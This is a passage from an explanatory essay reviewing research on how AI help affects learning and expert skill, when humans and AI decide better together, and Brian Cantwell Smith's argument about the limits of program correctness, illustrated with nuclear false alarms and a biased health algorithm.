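*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a school experiment that lasted longer than the online panel's fifteen minutes of fractions. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, for marks that counted. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, called GPT Base. Another used GPT Tutor, which had hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. The rest had their textbooks and notes. Each session ended with an exam that everyone took without help.

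During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, but in the exam they scored 17% lower. These percentages are relative, so if the textbook students had averaged 60 points in the exam, the GPT Base students would have averaged about 50. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the textbook group during practice and about the same in the exam.

Koch cites this experiment as evidence that a tutoring design can protect learning, and it is good evidence. But GPT Tutor had correct solutions from teachers as well as hints, while GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, according to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Many students copied GPT Base's answers, right or wrong, so they skipped the work and also learned incorrect mathematics. We can't tell from the exam scores how much each of these hurt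 them. In the fraction experiments, people did worse afterwards even though GPT-5 had the correct answers, so wrong answers may have enlarged the loss at the Turkish school, but a loss can occur without them.

Students with GPT Base mistakenly believed they had learned as much as anyone else, and those with GPT Tutor significantly overestimated how well they had done.

Few studies test people long after the practice. In one experiment that did, Barcaui's *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, university students took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less. The test measured memory of course material, so it is weak evidence about reasoning.

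For longer periods, researchers have to rely on records of ordinary study. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of data from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Because they couldn't see who used AI, they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. If students were using chatbots, their work on word problems should have changed after ChatGPT came out, while their work on graph problems should not have.

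Eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, study time on word problems had fallen, relative to graph problems, by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. It had not detectably changed among fifth-graders. College students' response times showed no such shift in supervised placement tests.

The evidence on learning is weaker. On supervised tests, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students had been getting 60% right, this would lower their score to about 53%. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers, and its 95% interval is a fall of 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%.

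Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could push the two results in opposite directions. That argument is less decisive than it sounds. The unsupervised rise only requires that students use AI during the test, which they might do however much they had learned. The supervised fall could then have a separate cause. For example, if newer students read less well than earlier ones, they would do worse on word problems in particular. The supervised data show no clear drift before ChatGPT, but they begin only in mid-2020. The students who took these tests also weren't the same ones whose study time the researchers had measured. (Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.)

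Still, the findings fit the school experiment. Many students probably now spend less time on problems a chatbot can do, but it is much less certain how much they have lost as a result.

### Experts who stop practising

Deskilling, in the strict sense, happens when an expert loses a skill, and there is less evidence for it than for students failing to learn a method in the first place. Maier and colleagues cite a clinical study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After months of working with AI, they found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without it than they had before it was introduced.

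That study was observational, as Liu and colleagues note. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with AI, so a change in patients or workload could also explain the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen also depends as much on perception as on reasoning. The result is worrying because a missed adenoma can become cancerous, but it can't show how quickly experts lose their skills, or whether they regain them after a few weeks without the AI.

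### Where practice with a machine has helped

When someone has no idea how to start a problem, help doesn't replace any practice, and they may learn more from a worked solution than from staring at the page. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help.

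Chess and Go players train with machines and then compete without them, so their results show the effects over a longer period. Chess computers reached players at different times in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used those differences to estimate the computers' effect on more than 20,000 players across 500,000 tournament games. Players with access to a chess computer improved, mainly because it gave them an opponent when human partners were scarce, though it didn't fully replace human partners. Players still had to find their own moves against the computer, so using it gave them more practice rather than less.

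Professional Go players made better decisions after programs became stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that the improvement remained even after leaving out every human move that matched the program's choice, so the players had learned more than a list of the program's moves. Seeing those moves alone may not have been enough to help them improve. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), professionals didn't change their strategy after watching the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player. They improved only once open-source programs let them see how a program had reached its choice.

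These comparisons are over time, so other changes in the game may have affected the results. Go professionals are also less likely than most people to rely on AI to think for them, since they make their living by playing without it.

Ordinary chess players behave more like the students with GPT Base. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani followed 216 chess-club members through twelve weeks of training at home. An app automatically alerted everyone at critical positions, and one group could also ask it to reveal a good move. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the group that could ask for moves improved by 30%, while the group with only the alerts improved by 64%. Both groups had AI help, so the comparison doesn't show how either kind of help compares with practising alone.

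The players who could ask for moves knew that they were relying on the app too much, and INSEAD Knowledge reports that they asked more and more often anyway. If people already know that they are asking for too much, notes telling them so, like those Maier and colleagues tried, may not help for long.

Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform where players can have a chess program analyse their finished games. Feedback on failures improved their later play, and feedback on successes made it worse. Players were far more likely to ask for feedback after a success.

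### The calculator reply

One reply is that Ana's score without the AI doesn't matter if she will always have the AI. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds, because a calculator is always nearby.

Liu and colleagues answer that people need some skills in order to learn others. A child who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra, even with tools. This is a good reason for caution in schools, but it applies less to adults who have already learned algebra. Rismanchian and colleagues reply that, in Shaw and Nave's terms, calculators allow offloading, while chatbots also allow surrender. They add that calculators caused no comparable decline in what students retained, but their study has no data on calculators.

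A more important difference from calculators is that AI systems make mistakes, so the people using them have to check their output, as Bastani and colleagues stress. Losing a skill is therefore a problem even when the tool is always available, because it makes mistakes harder to catch.

Ana's invented numbers give a rough idea of how much her lost skill matters. Her unaided score fell from 60% to 50%, and the AI was wrong on 3 of 20 problems. If she catches an AI error whenever she could have solved the problem herself, she would have caught an average of 1.8 of the three errors before and 1.5 now, so she gets 0.3 fewer problems right in every 20. With a chatbot as poor as GPT Base, which would get about ten wrong, she would get one fewer right. Without any AI, she would get two fewer right.

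So the calculator reply gets stronger as AI systems get more accurate, at least if all mistakes are equally serious. The sum also depends on Ana being as good at the problems the AI gets wrong as she is at any others, and she may not be.

It also matters which skill people lose. Wu and colleagues cite a programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI help weakened people's ability to read and debug code, which programmers need to find mistakes in AI-written code. In other cases, people can check an answer without being able to produce it. Someone who has forgotten how to solve an equation can still substitute the AI's answer and see whether the two sides match. But when the AI flags nothing, an endoscopist can check that result only by searching the bowel herself, with whatever skill she has left.

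## Whether a person and an AI together decide better than either alone

A hospital worried about its endoscopists losing their skill could train them more or, if the AI is more accurate than they are, let the AI decide alone. Psychologists were arguing about the second option long before language models existed.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In clinical prediction, an expert judges the available information. In statistical prediction, a formula combines the information in the same way every time. For example, an admissions officer might read an applicant's whole file and estimate her first-year grades, while a formula would multiply her school marks and test score by fixed weights and add the results.

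Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, cite Meehl and two later reviews for the finding that statistical methods are often more accurate than experts on average.

The case for delegating decisions outright is that overruling a more accurate formula at random makes the results worse. Suppose a formula is right 80% of the time and an expert 70%. If she replaces a random tenth of its answers with her own, accuracy falls to 79%. Overruling the formula helps only if she can tell which of its answers are wrong.

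Higher overall accuracy may not be enough to justify delegation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A rule that declares everyone healthy is right 95% of the time but misses every case. A doctor who finds 40 of the 50 cases and wrongly diagnoses 60 healthy patients is right only 93% of the time, but nobody would replace her with the rule. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, attribute to Meehl the stricter standard that a formula must beat the expert both at detecting the disease and at ruling it out. Meehl also allowed for uncommon cases in which the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

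### Better than the person, or better than both

Meehl compared an expert with a formula. When the expert can see the formula's answer, researchers can also score the two together. The pair may do better than the person alone, or better than whichever of the two is more accurate alone. The second result is called complementarity.

In the law-school experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people did better with ChatGPT than without it, but ChatGPT alone did slightly better still.

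Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe a clearer example from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. People did different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Change from people alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
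| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI raised people's accuracy more on the hotel reviews than on the birds. But the AI alone was better at catching fake reviews than people using it were, while people and the AI together identified birds better than either did alone. Without a test of the AI alone, the hotel reviews would have looked like the greater success.

### What 106 experiments found

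Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the pairs did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

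That second average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 but better than the people alone by 0.74.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation, which also fits the reversal, is that people mostly keep their own answer and change it only occasionally. This habit does little harm when they are better at the task than the AI, but it wastes much of a stronger AI's advice.

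The experiments come from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. About 85% of the results concern choices among fixed options, and people nearly always made the final decision. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the estimated gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.19, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.48. That estimate comes from only 34 results.

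The results also varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in complementarity reflects something other than sampling error, so the average loss of 0.23 is a poor guide to any particular task. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. The complementarity results showed no such pattern.

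### Whether newer AI changes the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, and the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies, so the larger loss doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI. Stronger AI could also widen the gap by itself if people keep using advice the same way.

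AI agents did nearly all the work of this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI, from a different company, found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes from 30 papers, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. We can therefore be fairly confident that the average pair does worse than the better partner alone, but how much worse is uncertain.

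Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the division of work may not be the reason. Vaccaro and colleagues compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to show whether it helped.

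Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one they were associated with larger gains over people alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the papers behind the 2024 result and finds a possible reason for the mixed record. Explanations were associated with people and AI together doing better than either alone when people learned afterwards whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they did not. People who never see the outcome can't find out which explanations to trust. This is again a comparison between studies, and only an experiment that gives feedback to some people and not others could show whether feedback causes the difference.

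### Where a gain could come from

If a pair simply chooses between the person's answer and the AI's, it can be right only when at least one of them is. How much it can gain therefore depends on how accurate each of them is and how often they fail on the same problems. Here are three invented pairs, with the results for 100 problems:

| Pair | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
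|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 80% accurate, unrelated errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Each 80% accurate, identical errors | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 95% and 60% accurate, unrelated errors | 57 | 38 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80% of problems correctly. If their errors are independent, together they could reach 96% by always siding with whoever is right. If they fail on exactly the same problems, they can't improve on 80%, whichever answers they choose. The two cases differ only in error correlation, which is how much more often two reasoners fail on the same problems than their accuracies alone would produce.

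The third pair could reach 98%, but that would be hard, because the two disagree on 41 problems and the weaker partner is right on only three of them. If the pair sides with the weaker partner on those three and wrongly on four others, it does worse than the stronger partner alone.

Steyvers and colleagues (2022) modeled this problem mathematically, with the person and the AI also reporting how confident they are. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026), the theory gives conditions under which a person and an AI do better together than a team of people or a team of AI systems. A second person who is as accurate as the AI may still add less if she tends to make the same mistakes as the first person.

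Campagner and colleagues analyse the cases where the person and the AI disagree, assuming that their shared answer stands whenever they agree. The pair then beats the AI alone if the person overrules more of its wrong answers than of its right ones. It beats the person alone if following the AI corrects more of the person's answers than it spoils. Campagner and colleagues prove that complementarity, where the pair beats both, requires these two conditions and nothing else. Ana, the invented insurance assessor, failed the first condition because she overruled more of the AI's right answers than of its wrong ones.

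The proof is little more than arithmetic, and a hospital can't use it to predict whether its doctors will meet the conditions. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, make the same complaint about complementarity in general. Researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the patient in front of her.

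### Why no fixed rule can guarantee a gain

A hospital might try to take this choice away from the doctor with a fixed rule, such as always following whoever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that such rules have a basic limit. The theorem assumes that the person and the AI both give calibrated forecasts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) interprets the theorem as showing that, except under restrictive conditions, combining the forecasts can't be relied on to beat both without information about how they relate to each other.

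An invented example shows why calibration isn't enough. At each of two hospitals, a doctor gives 100 patients a 70% chance of disease, and 70 of them have it. The AI gives 50 of the 100 patients at each hospital a 40% chance. Of those 50, 45 are ill at the first hospital and 20 at the second. The doctors and the AI can all still be perfectly calibrated, because calibration is an average over everyone who gets the same forecast, and patients outside these groups of 50 can make up the difference.

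A rule that uses only the doctor's 70% and the AI's 40% must give the same diagnosis at both hospitals. But "ill" is the better answer at the first and "healthy" at the second, so the rule gives the worse answer at one of them.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a particular pair may still do better than either member alone. A hospital with enough records could also look up what happened to earlier patients with the same two forecasts. Campagner and colleagues add that a person can use the details of a case, which a rule based only on overall accuracy ignores.

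Byun and Wilder study a weaker requirement than complementarity. They ask when a person who is unsure how good an AI is can be certain that using it will beat ignoring it. In the simplest version of their theory, the person can be certain if the AI's forecasts rise and fall with the truth by at least some known amount and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If she guesses too high when the AI guesses too low, giving its forecast a little weight cancels some of her error.

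If their errors tend to go the same way, the guarantee depends on how good she is. If half the variation in her forecasts is error, the covariance of her errors with the AI's (a measure of how far they move together) must be less than half the AI's minimum covariance with the truth. If only a tenth is error, it must be less than a tenth. An expert can therefore share much less error with the AI than a beginner can before the guarantee disappears.

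Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on sets of forecasting and social-science questions. Asking the model to focus on what others might have missed reduced this tendency but didn't reliably remove it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When two sources agree, it is natural to become more confident. How much more depends on whether they relied on the same evidence.

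Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the ill patients and 1% of the healthy ones. Out of 100,000 patients, each flags 70 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so a single flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If the doctor and the AI use different evidence and make unrelated errors, both will flag 49 of the ill patients and about 10 of the healthy ones. Two flags then mean an 83% chance, which could justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

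Now suppose the AI looked at the same X-ray as the doctor and reacted to the same shadow. In the extreme case, its flag only repeats hers, so the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent second opinion will think the chance is 83%. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

To see how much harm it does, Amin and colleagues imagine a person who weighs all the evidence correctly, except that she treats everything from the AI as new. They define the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. If *A* is the strength of the AI's evidence and *T* is the total strength of the AI's evidence, her own evidence and what everyone knew beforehand, her average squared error is

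1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*².

The first term is the error she would make if the AI's evidence were all new, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The following table applies the formula with an overlap of 60% and with the strength of her own evidence and of the background knowledge both set to 1. Lower numbers are better.

| Strength of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting twice | Best possible combination |
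|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weakest AI makes her decisions slightly worse, because it gives her little new information and she puts too much weight on what she already knew. With the middle AI, the pair decides better than either alone. The strongest AI decides better without her. Even a weak AI would help her if the overlap were below 50%. With these strengths, the pair could never outperform both her and the AI alone if the overlap were above 75%.

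In every row, the best possible combination is better than the AI alone. So in this theory, the only reason to let the AI decide alone is that the person misuses its advice, and teaching her to recognise shared evidence would widen the range of cases in which she improves the decision. Making the AI stronger doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it learns more from the same kind of records, new and familiar evidence will grow in about the same proportion. Giving it a different source, such as a new sensor, could change that.

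The theory optimistically assumes that people know exactly how reliable the AI is. Amin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some conditions, because the radiologists combined the predictions poorly with their own information.

### Doctors who reject good advice

Campagner and colleagues also reanalysed seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of this table come from their counts. The second-to-last column shows how often doctors who were wrong switched to the right answer when the AI had it. The last column shows how often doctors who were right stayed right when the AI was wrong.

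| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Accepted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
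| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The doctors did better with the AI than without it in all seven studies, but doctors using the AI beat the AI alone only in the last three. Those were also the only three in which the doctors alone were more accurate than the AI, though by only about a point for spinal fractures. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same reversal.

In the first four studies, doctors lost far more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by following wrong advice. They resisted at least 85% of the wrong advice that contradicted a right answer of their own. In the knee study, radiologists were wrong and the AI right in 284 readings, and the radiologists stayed wrong in 238 of them. Campagner and colleagues call the failure in these four studies a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts don't support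 that explanation well.

The doctors gave the AI far too little weight, whereas the people in Shaw and Nave's study who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong answers. The doctors were experts and had already committed to a diagnosis, while Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask for help with a puzzle. Either difference could explain the contrast. Correlation neglect can't explain the knee readings, because it would lead people to give the AI too much weight.

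The seven studies have weaknesses. Five used a simulated AI, and the doctors judged images, traces and video clips rather than treating patients. The largest gain, nine points for spinal fractures, comes from seven orthopaedists looking at 12 X-rays. Each doctor's first answer served as the comparison, so the measured benefit of the AI includes the benefit of a second look. In the study of growths in the large bowel, doctors corrected their answers in 245 readings where both they and the AI had first been wrong, which the AI's advice can hardly explain.

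### Hand over the decision, or keep the person

The argument for automation is strongest when the AI is much more accurate than the person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An AI system got 80% to 85.5% of the diagnoses right, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. With a gap that large, a doctor who overrules the AI will usually be wrong, as in the third invented pair above.

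The gap between AI and doctors is probably smaller in practice. Margondai and colleagues note that the cases were unusually hard and that the physicians were generalists who couldn't search the internet or ask a colleague. The study was also a preprint from the company that built the system. But letting the AI decide alone can be more accurate even when its lead is smaller. In the four clinical studies where the AI was ahead, it led by three to eleven points, and the doctors' final decisions were still less accurate than the AI's answers.

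One reply is that people know things the AI doesn't. A physician may have information that isn't in the patient's structured health record, and ignoring her judgment would lose that information. Guo and colleagues show how to measure what her judgment adds, by asking how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with both her decisions and the AI's forecasts than with the forecasts alone.

Suppose an AI gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of becoming ill, and 30 of them do. A doctor who has met them was worried about 20. If 15 of those 20 become ill, compared with 15 of the other 80, she knows something that the AI's forecast leaves out. If six of the 20 become ill, that is also 30%, so her worry adds nothing to the forecast. A hospital with good records can therefore check a doctor's claim to have information the AI lacks, rather than accept or dismiss it on principle.

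The same measure can help people choose an AI. In an online experiment by Guo and colleagues, people improved more with an AI that supplied more of the information missing from their own judgments. They also improved more when an explanation highlighted the missing information than when they saw only a standard explanation.

Another reply is that other things matter besides accuracy. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a person and an AI together can do well overall while making more errors about some groups of people, and that institutions also have to consider fairness, the law and who is accountable. Some errors also do more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues mention radiology and bail decisions, where keeping a person who prevents a few very harmful mistakes may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate on average.

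Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and one of them does as much harm as 50 ordinary errors. The total harm equals that of 19 + 50 = 69 ordinary errors. If a person working with the AI makes 40 errors in the same cases, all of them ordinary, the harm is less, although there are twice as many errors. This argument works only if the person catches the disastrous error, and a hospital or court would have to check whether that happens.

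Accountability is a weaker reason for letting someone overrule the AI in each case, because a named doctor can be accountable for choosing the system, monitoring its results and stopping its use without having the final say on every diagnosis. If her corrections make the diagnoses less accurate, giving her the final say leaves patients worse off.

Keeping a person involved in the decision also takes time. Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers should weigh any gain in accuracy against the effort it takes, since a slightly more accurate pair may need long deliberation or constant monitoring.

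The evidence favours letting the AI decide where tests show that it performs better than both the person alone and the two together, and where its errors are no more harmful or unfair than theirs. Most of the researchers never tested the AI alone, and if organisations are like them, few can know whether they are in that position. Even where the AI should decide, the person may still have useful information. A doctor who learns from a patient that he has stopped taking his medicine can enter that fact before the AI makes its forecast, if the system has a place to record it.

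## Correct reasoning on a simplified picture of the world

If a hospital's AI system has nowhere to record that a patient has stopped taking his medicine, it will make its forecast as if he were still taking it. The forecast may then be wrong even if every step of the calculation is right. Like the argument about golden toasters, the reasoning is valid but unsound, because it starts from a false premise.

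In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that this can happen to any computer program, even one its makers have proved correct. He wrote the paper for a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war, when engineers were proposing systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles.

### What a proof of correctness proves

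Smith starts from the fact that programs act on the real world, for example by landing planes and administering drugs to patients.

A program chooses an action based on a description of the world. Smith calls this description a model, but "representation" is clearer because "model" now also means a language model. A program that sets drug doses might represent each patient by weight alone and assume that the body absorbs the drug in proportion to weight.

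Any representation has to leave things out, because a program that considered everything about a patient would never finish calculating a dose. Most omissions do no harm, but some do. Smith describes traffic lights that detect waiting cars by their metal and can miss a cyclist, because a bicycle contains too little iron. He also once saw a light turn green for the cross traffic while a slow tractor was only halfway through the intersection.

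Some programmers hoped to eliminate errors by proving programs correct, so Smith asks what such a proof shows. A programmer writes a specification of what the program should achieve, and then the program itself, which states how to achieve it. The proof shows that any machine following the program will meet the specification.

Suppose a program's specification is to return two numbers that multiply to give a third. For 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. That meets the specification, so the proof was right. If the programmer adds a rule that neither number may be 1, the program may then return −1 and −14.

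The proof compares two descriptions written in the same terms. If those terms leave out something important, both descriptions leave it out and the proof still succeeds. Logicians have a precise theory of how formal statements relate to the abstract structures they describe, but Smith knew of no theory of how those structures relate to the world. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call what they prove "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

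Smith argues that care alone can't make a specification complete, though a more careful programmer would have ruled out 1 and 14 from the start. A specification might say that a refrigerator must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. A customer could put a running toaster inside, or unplug the refrigerator, and complain that it no longer meets the specification. Nobody would take the complaint seriously, because people fill the gaps in a specification with common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked.

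The software safety expert Nancy Leveson later made the stronger claim, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If so, the fault lies in what people asked the program to do rather than in how it did it. In *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, Ladkin cites a collection of computer failures with more varied causes, including human carelessness.

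### The moon and the clouds

Smith's main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American nuclear command centre received signals from its radar at Thule, in Greenland, that a massive Soviet missile attack was under way. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9%. The radar had picked up what the National Security Archive calls "echoes from the moon".

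The radar correctly detected something big coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would appear. The system misidentified it because the moon was not among the possibilities its designers had considered.

A figure like 99.9% can account only for the explanations that the designers included. In an invented example, a warning system considers just two causes of an echo, missiles and electronic noise, and calculates that missiles are 999 times as likely as noise. The chance of an attack is then 999/1,000, or 99.9%. If the system also considers the rising moon, and the moon is 99 times as likely as missiles, the chance of an attack falls to about 1%, even though the original calculation contained no mistake.

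The people who assessed the alarm could use facts that the radar's calculation left out. Smith lists three: international tension wasn't especially high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. He credits their common sense, but Wright notes that accounts of the night conflict. Some describe a calm check, and others describe something closer to panic. Scientists found a reliable fix within weeks because they now knew about the problem. A proof of correctness in advance wouldn't have revealed it, since the proof would have compared the program with a specification that didn't mention the moon.

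The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker near Moscow that validated warnings from new satellites, which reported one American missile launch and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably caused it. The designers had chosen a grazing angle of view so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, the base and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

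Petrov decided that the alarm was false because he believed the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive strike, never with five missiles. Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radar can't have helped him much when he decided. Forden and colleagues estimate that the satellites gave perhaps 30 minutes' warning and radar at most 15, so radar would have detected missiles only about 15 minutes after the alert. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which describes his judgement as largely a guess and quotes him on the "funny feeling" in his gut.

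Petrov knew things about strategy and the system's flaws that the satellite data did not include. But his rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles was also a simplification, and it would have failed against an enemy who planned a small first strike. He was right once, and the case became famous because he was right, so it tells us little about how often an officer who overrules a warning system would be right.

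### Small worlds and the frame problem

The statistician Leonard Savage had described the same limit in his own theory of rational choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he imagines a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so a small table covers every outcome.

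With such a table, she can calculate which choice is better. If the chance of a rotten egg is *p*, using the bowl risks five good eggs, so she loses 5*p* eggs on average. If washing a saucer is as bad as losing a tenth of an egg, she should use the saucer whenever 5*p* is more than 0.1, or *p* is above 2%.

Savage called a simplified situation like this a "small world". He thought it would be absurd to plan for everything in advance this way even for a picnic, let alone a life. Later writers use the term "large worlds" for situations that no such table covers. The cook's table has no column for a guest who is allergic to eggs, and she won't find the omission by redoing the arithmetic.

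Early AI researchers met a related difficulty, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). A robot that reasons in formal logic has to be told both what an action changes and what it doesn't. If the robot is told only that painting a box changes its colour, it can't deduce that the box stays in the same place. With 100 possible actions and 200 facts about the world, a programmer might need nearly 20,000 statements to specify which facts each action leaves unchanged. Logicians have since found compact ways to say that everything stays the same unless stated otherwise. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett saw a wider problem that these methods don't solve, which is how a reasoner can ignore nearly all irrelevant facts without first checking whether each one matters.

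### A missing fact

Representations can fail in several ways, and each needs a different fix. The simplest is a missing fact. Meehl, who compared experts with formulas, gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will almost surely go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so anyone who knows about the accident should overrule it.

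Meehl invented the professor with the broken leg, but the moon over Thule was a real example of a missing fact. People can often add such a fact to the simplified picture once they know about it, but they can't add them all in advance, because each is rare and there are a great many.

### A stand-in for what matters

A representation can also contain a variable that stands in for the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helped an American hospital choose patients for extra care. The hospital wanted to find those with the greatest health needs. The program instead predicted the cost of each patient's care, since sicker people usually cost more to treat.

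The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

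When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to make the program predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess illness among Black patients fell by 84%. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed the problem, because the program already predicted costs well.

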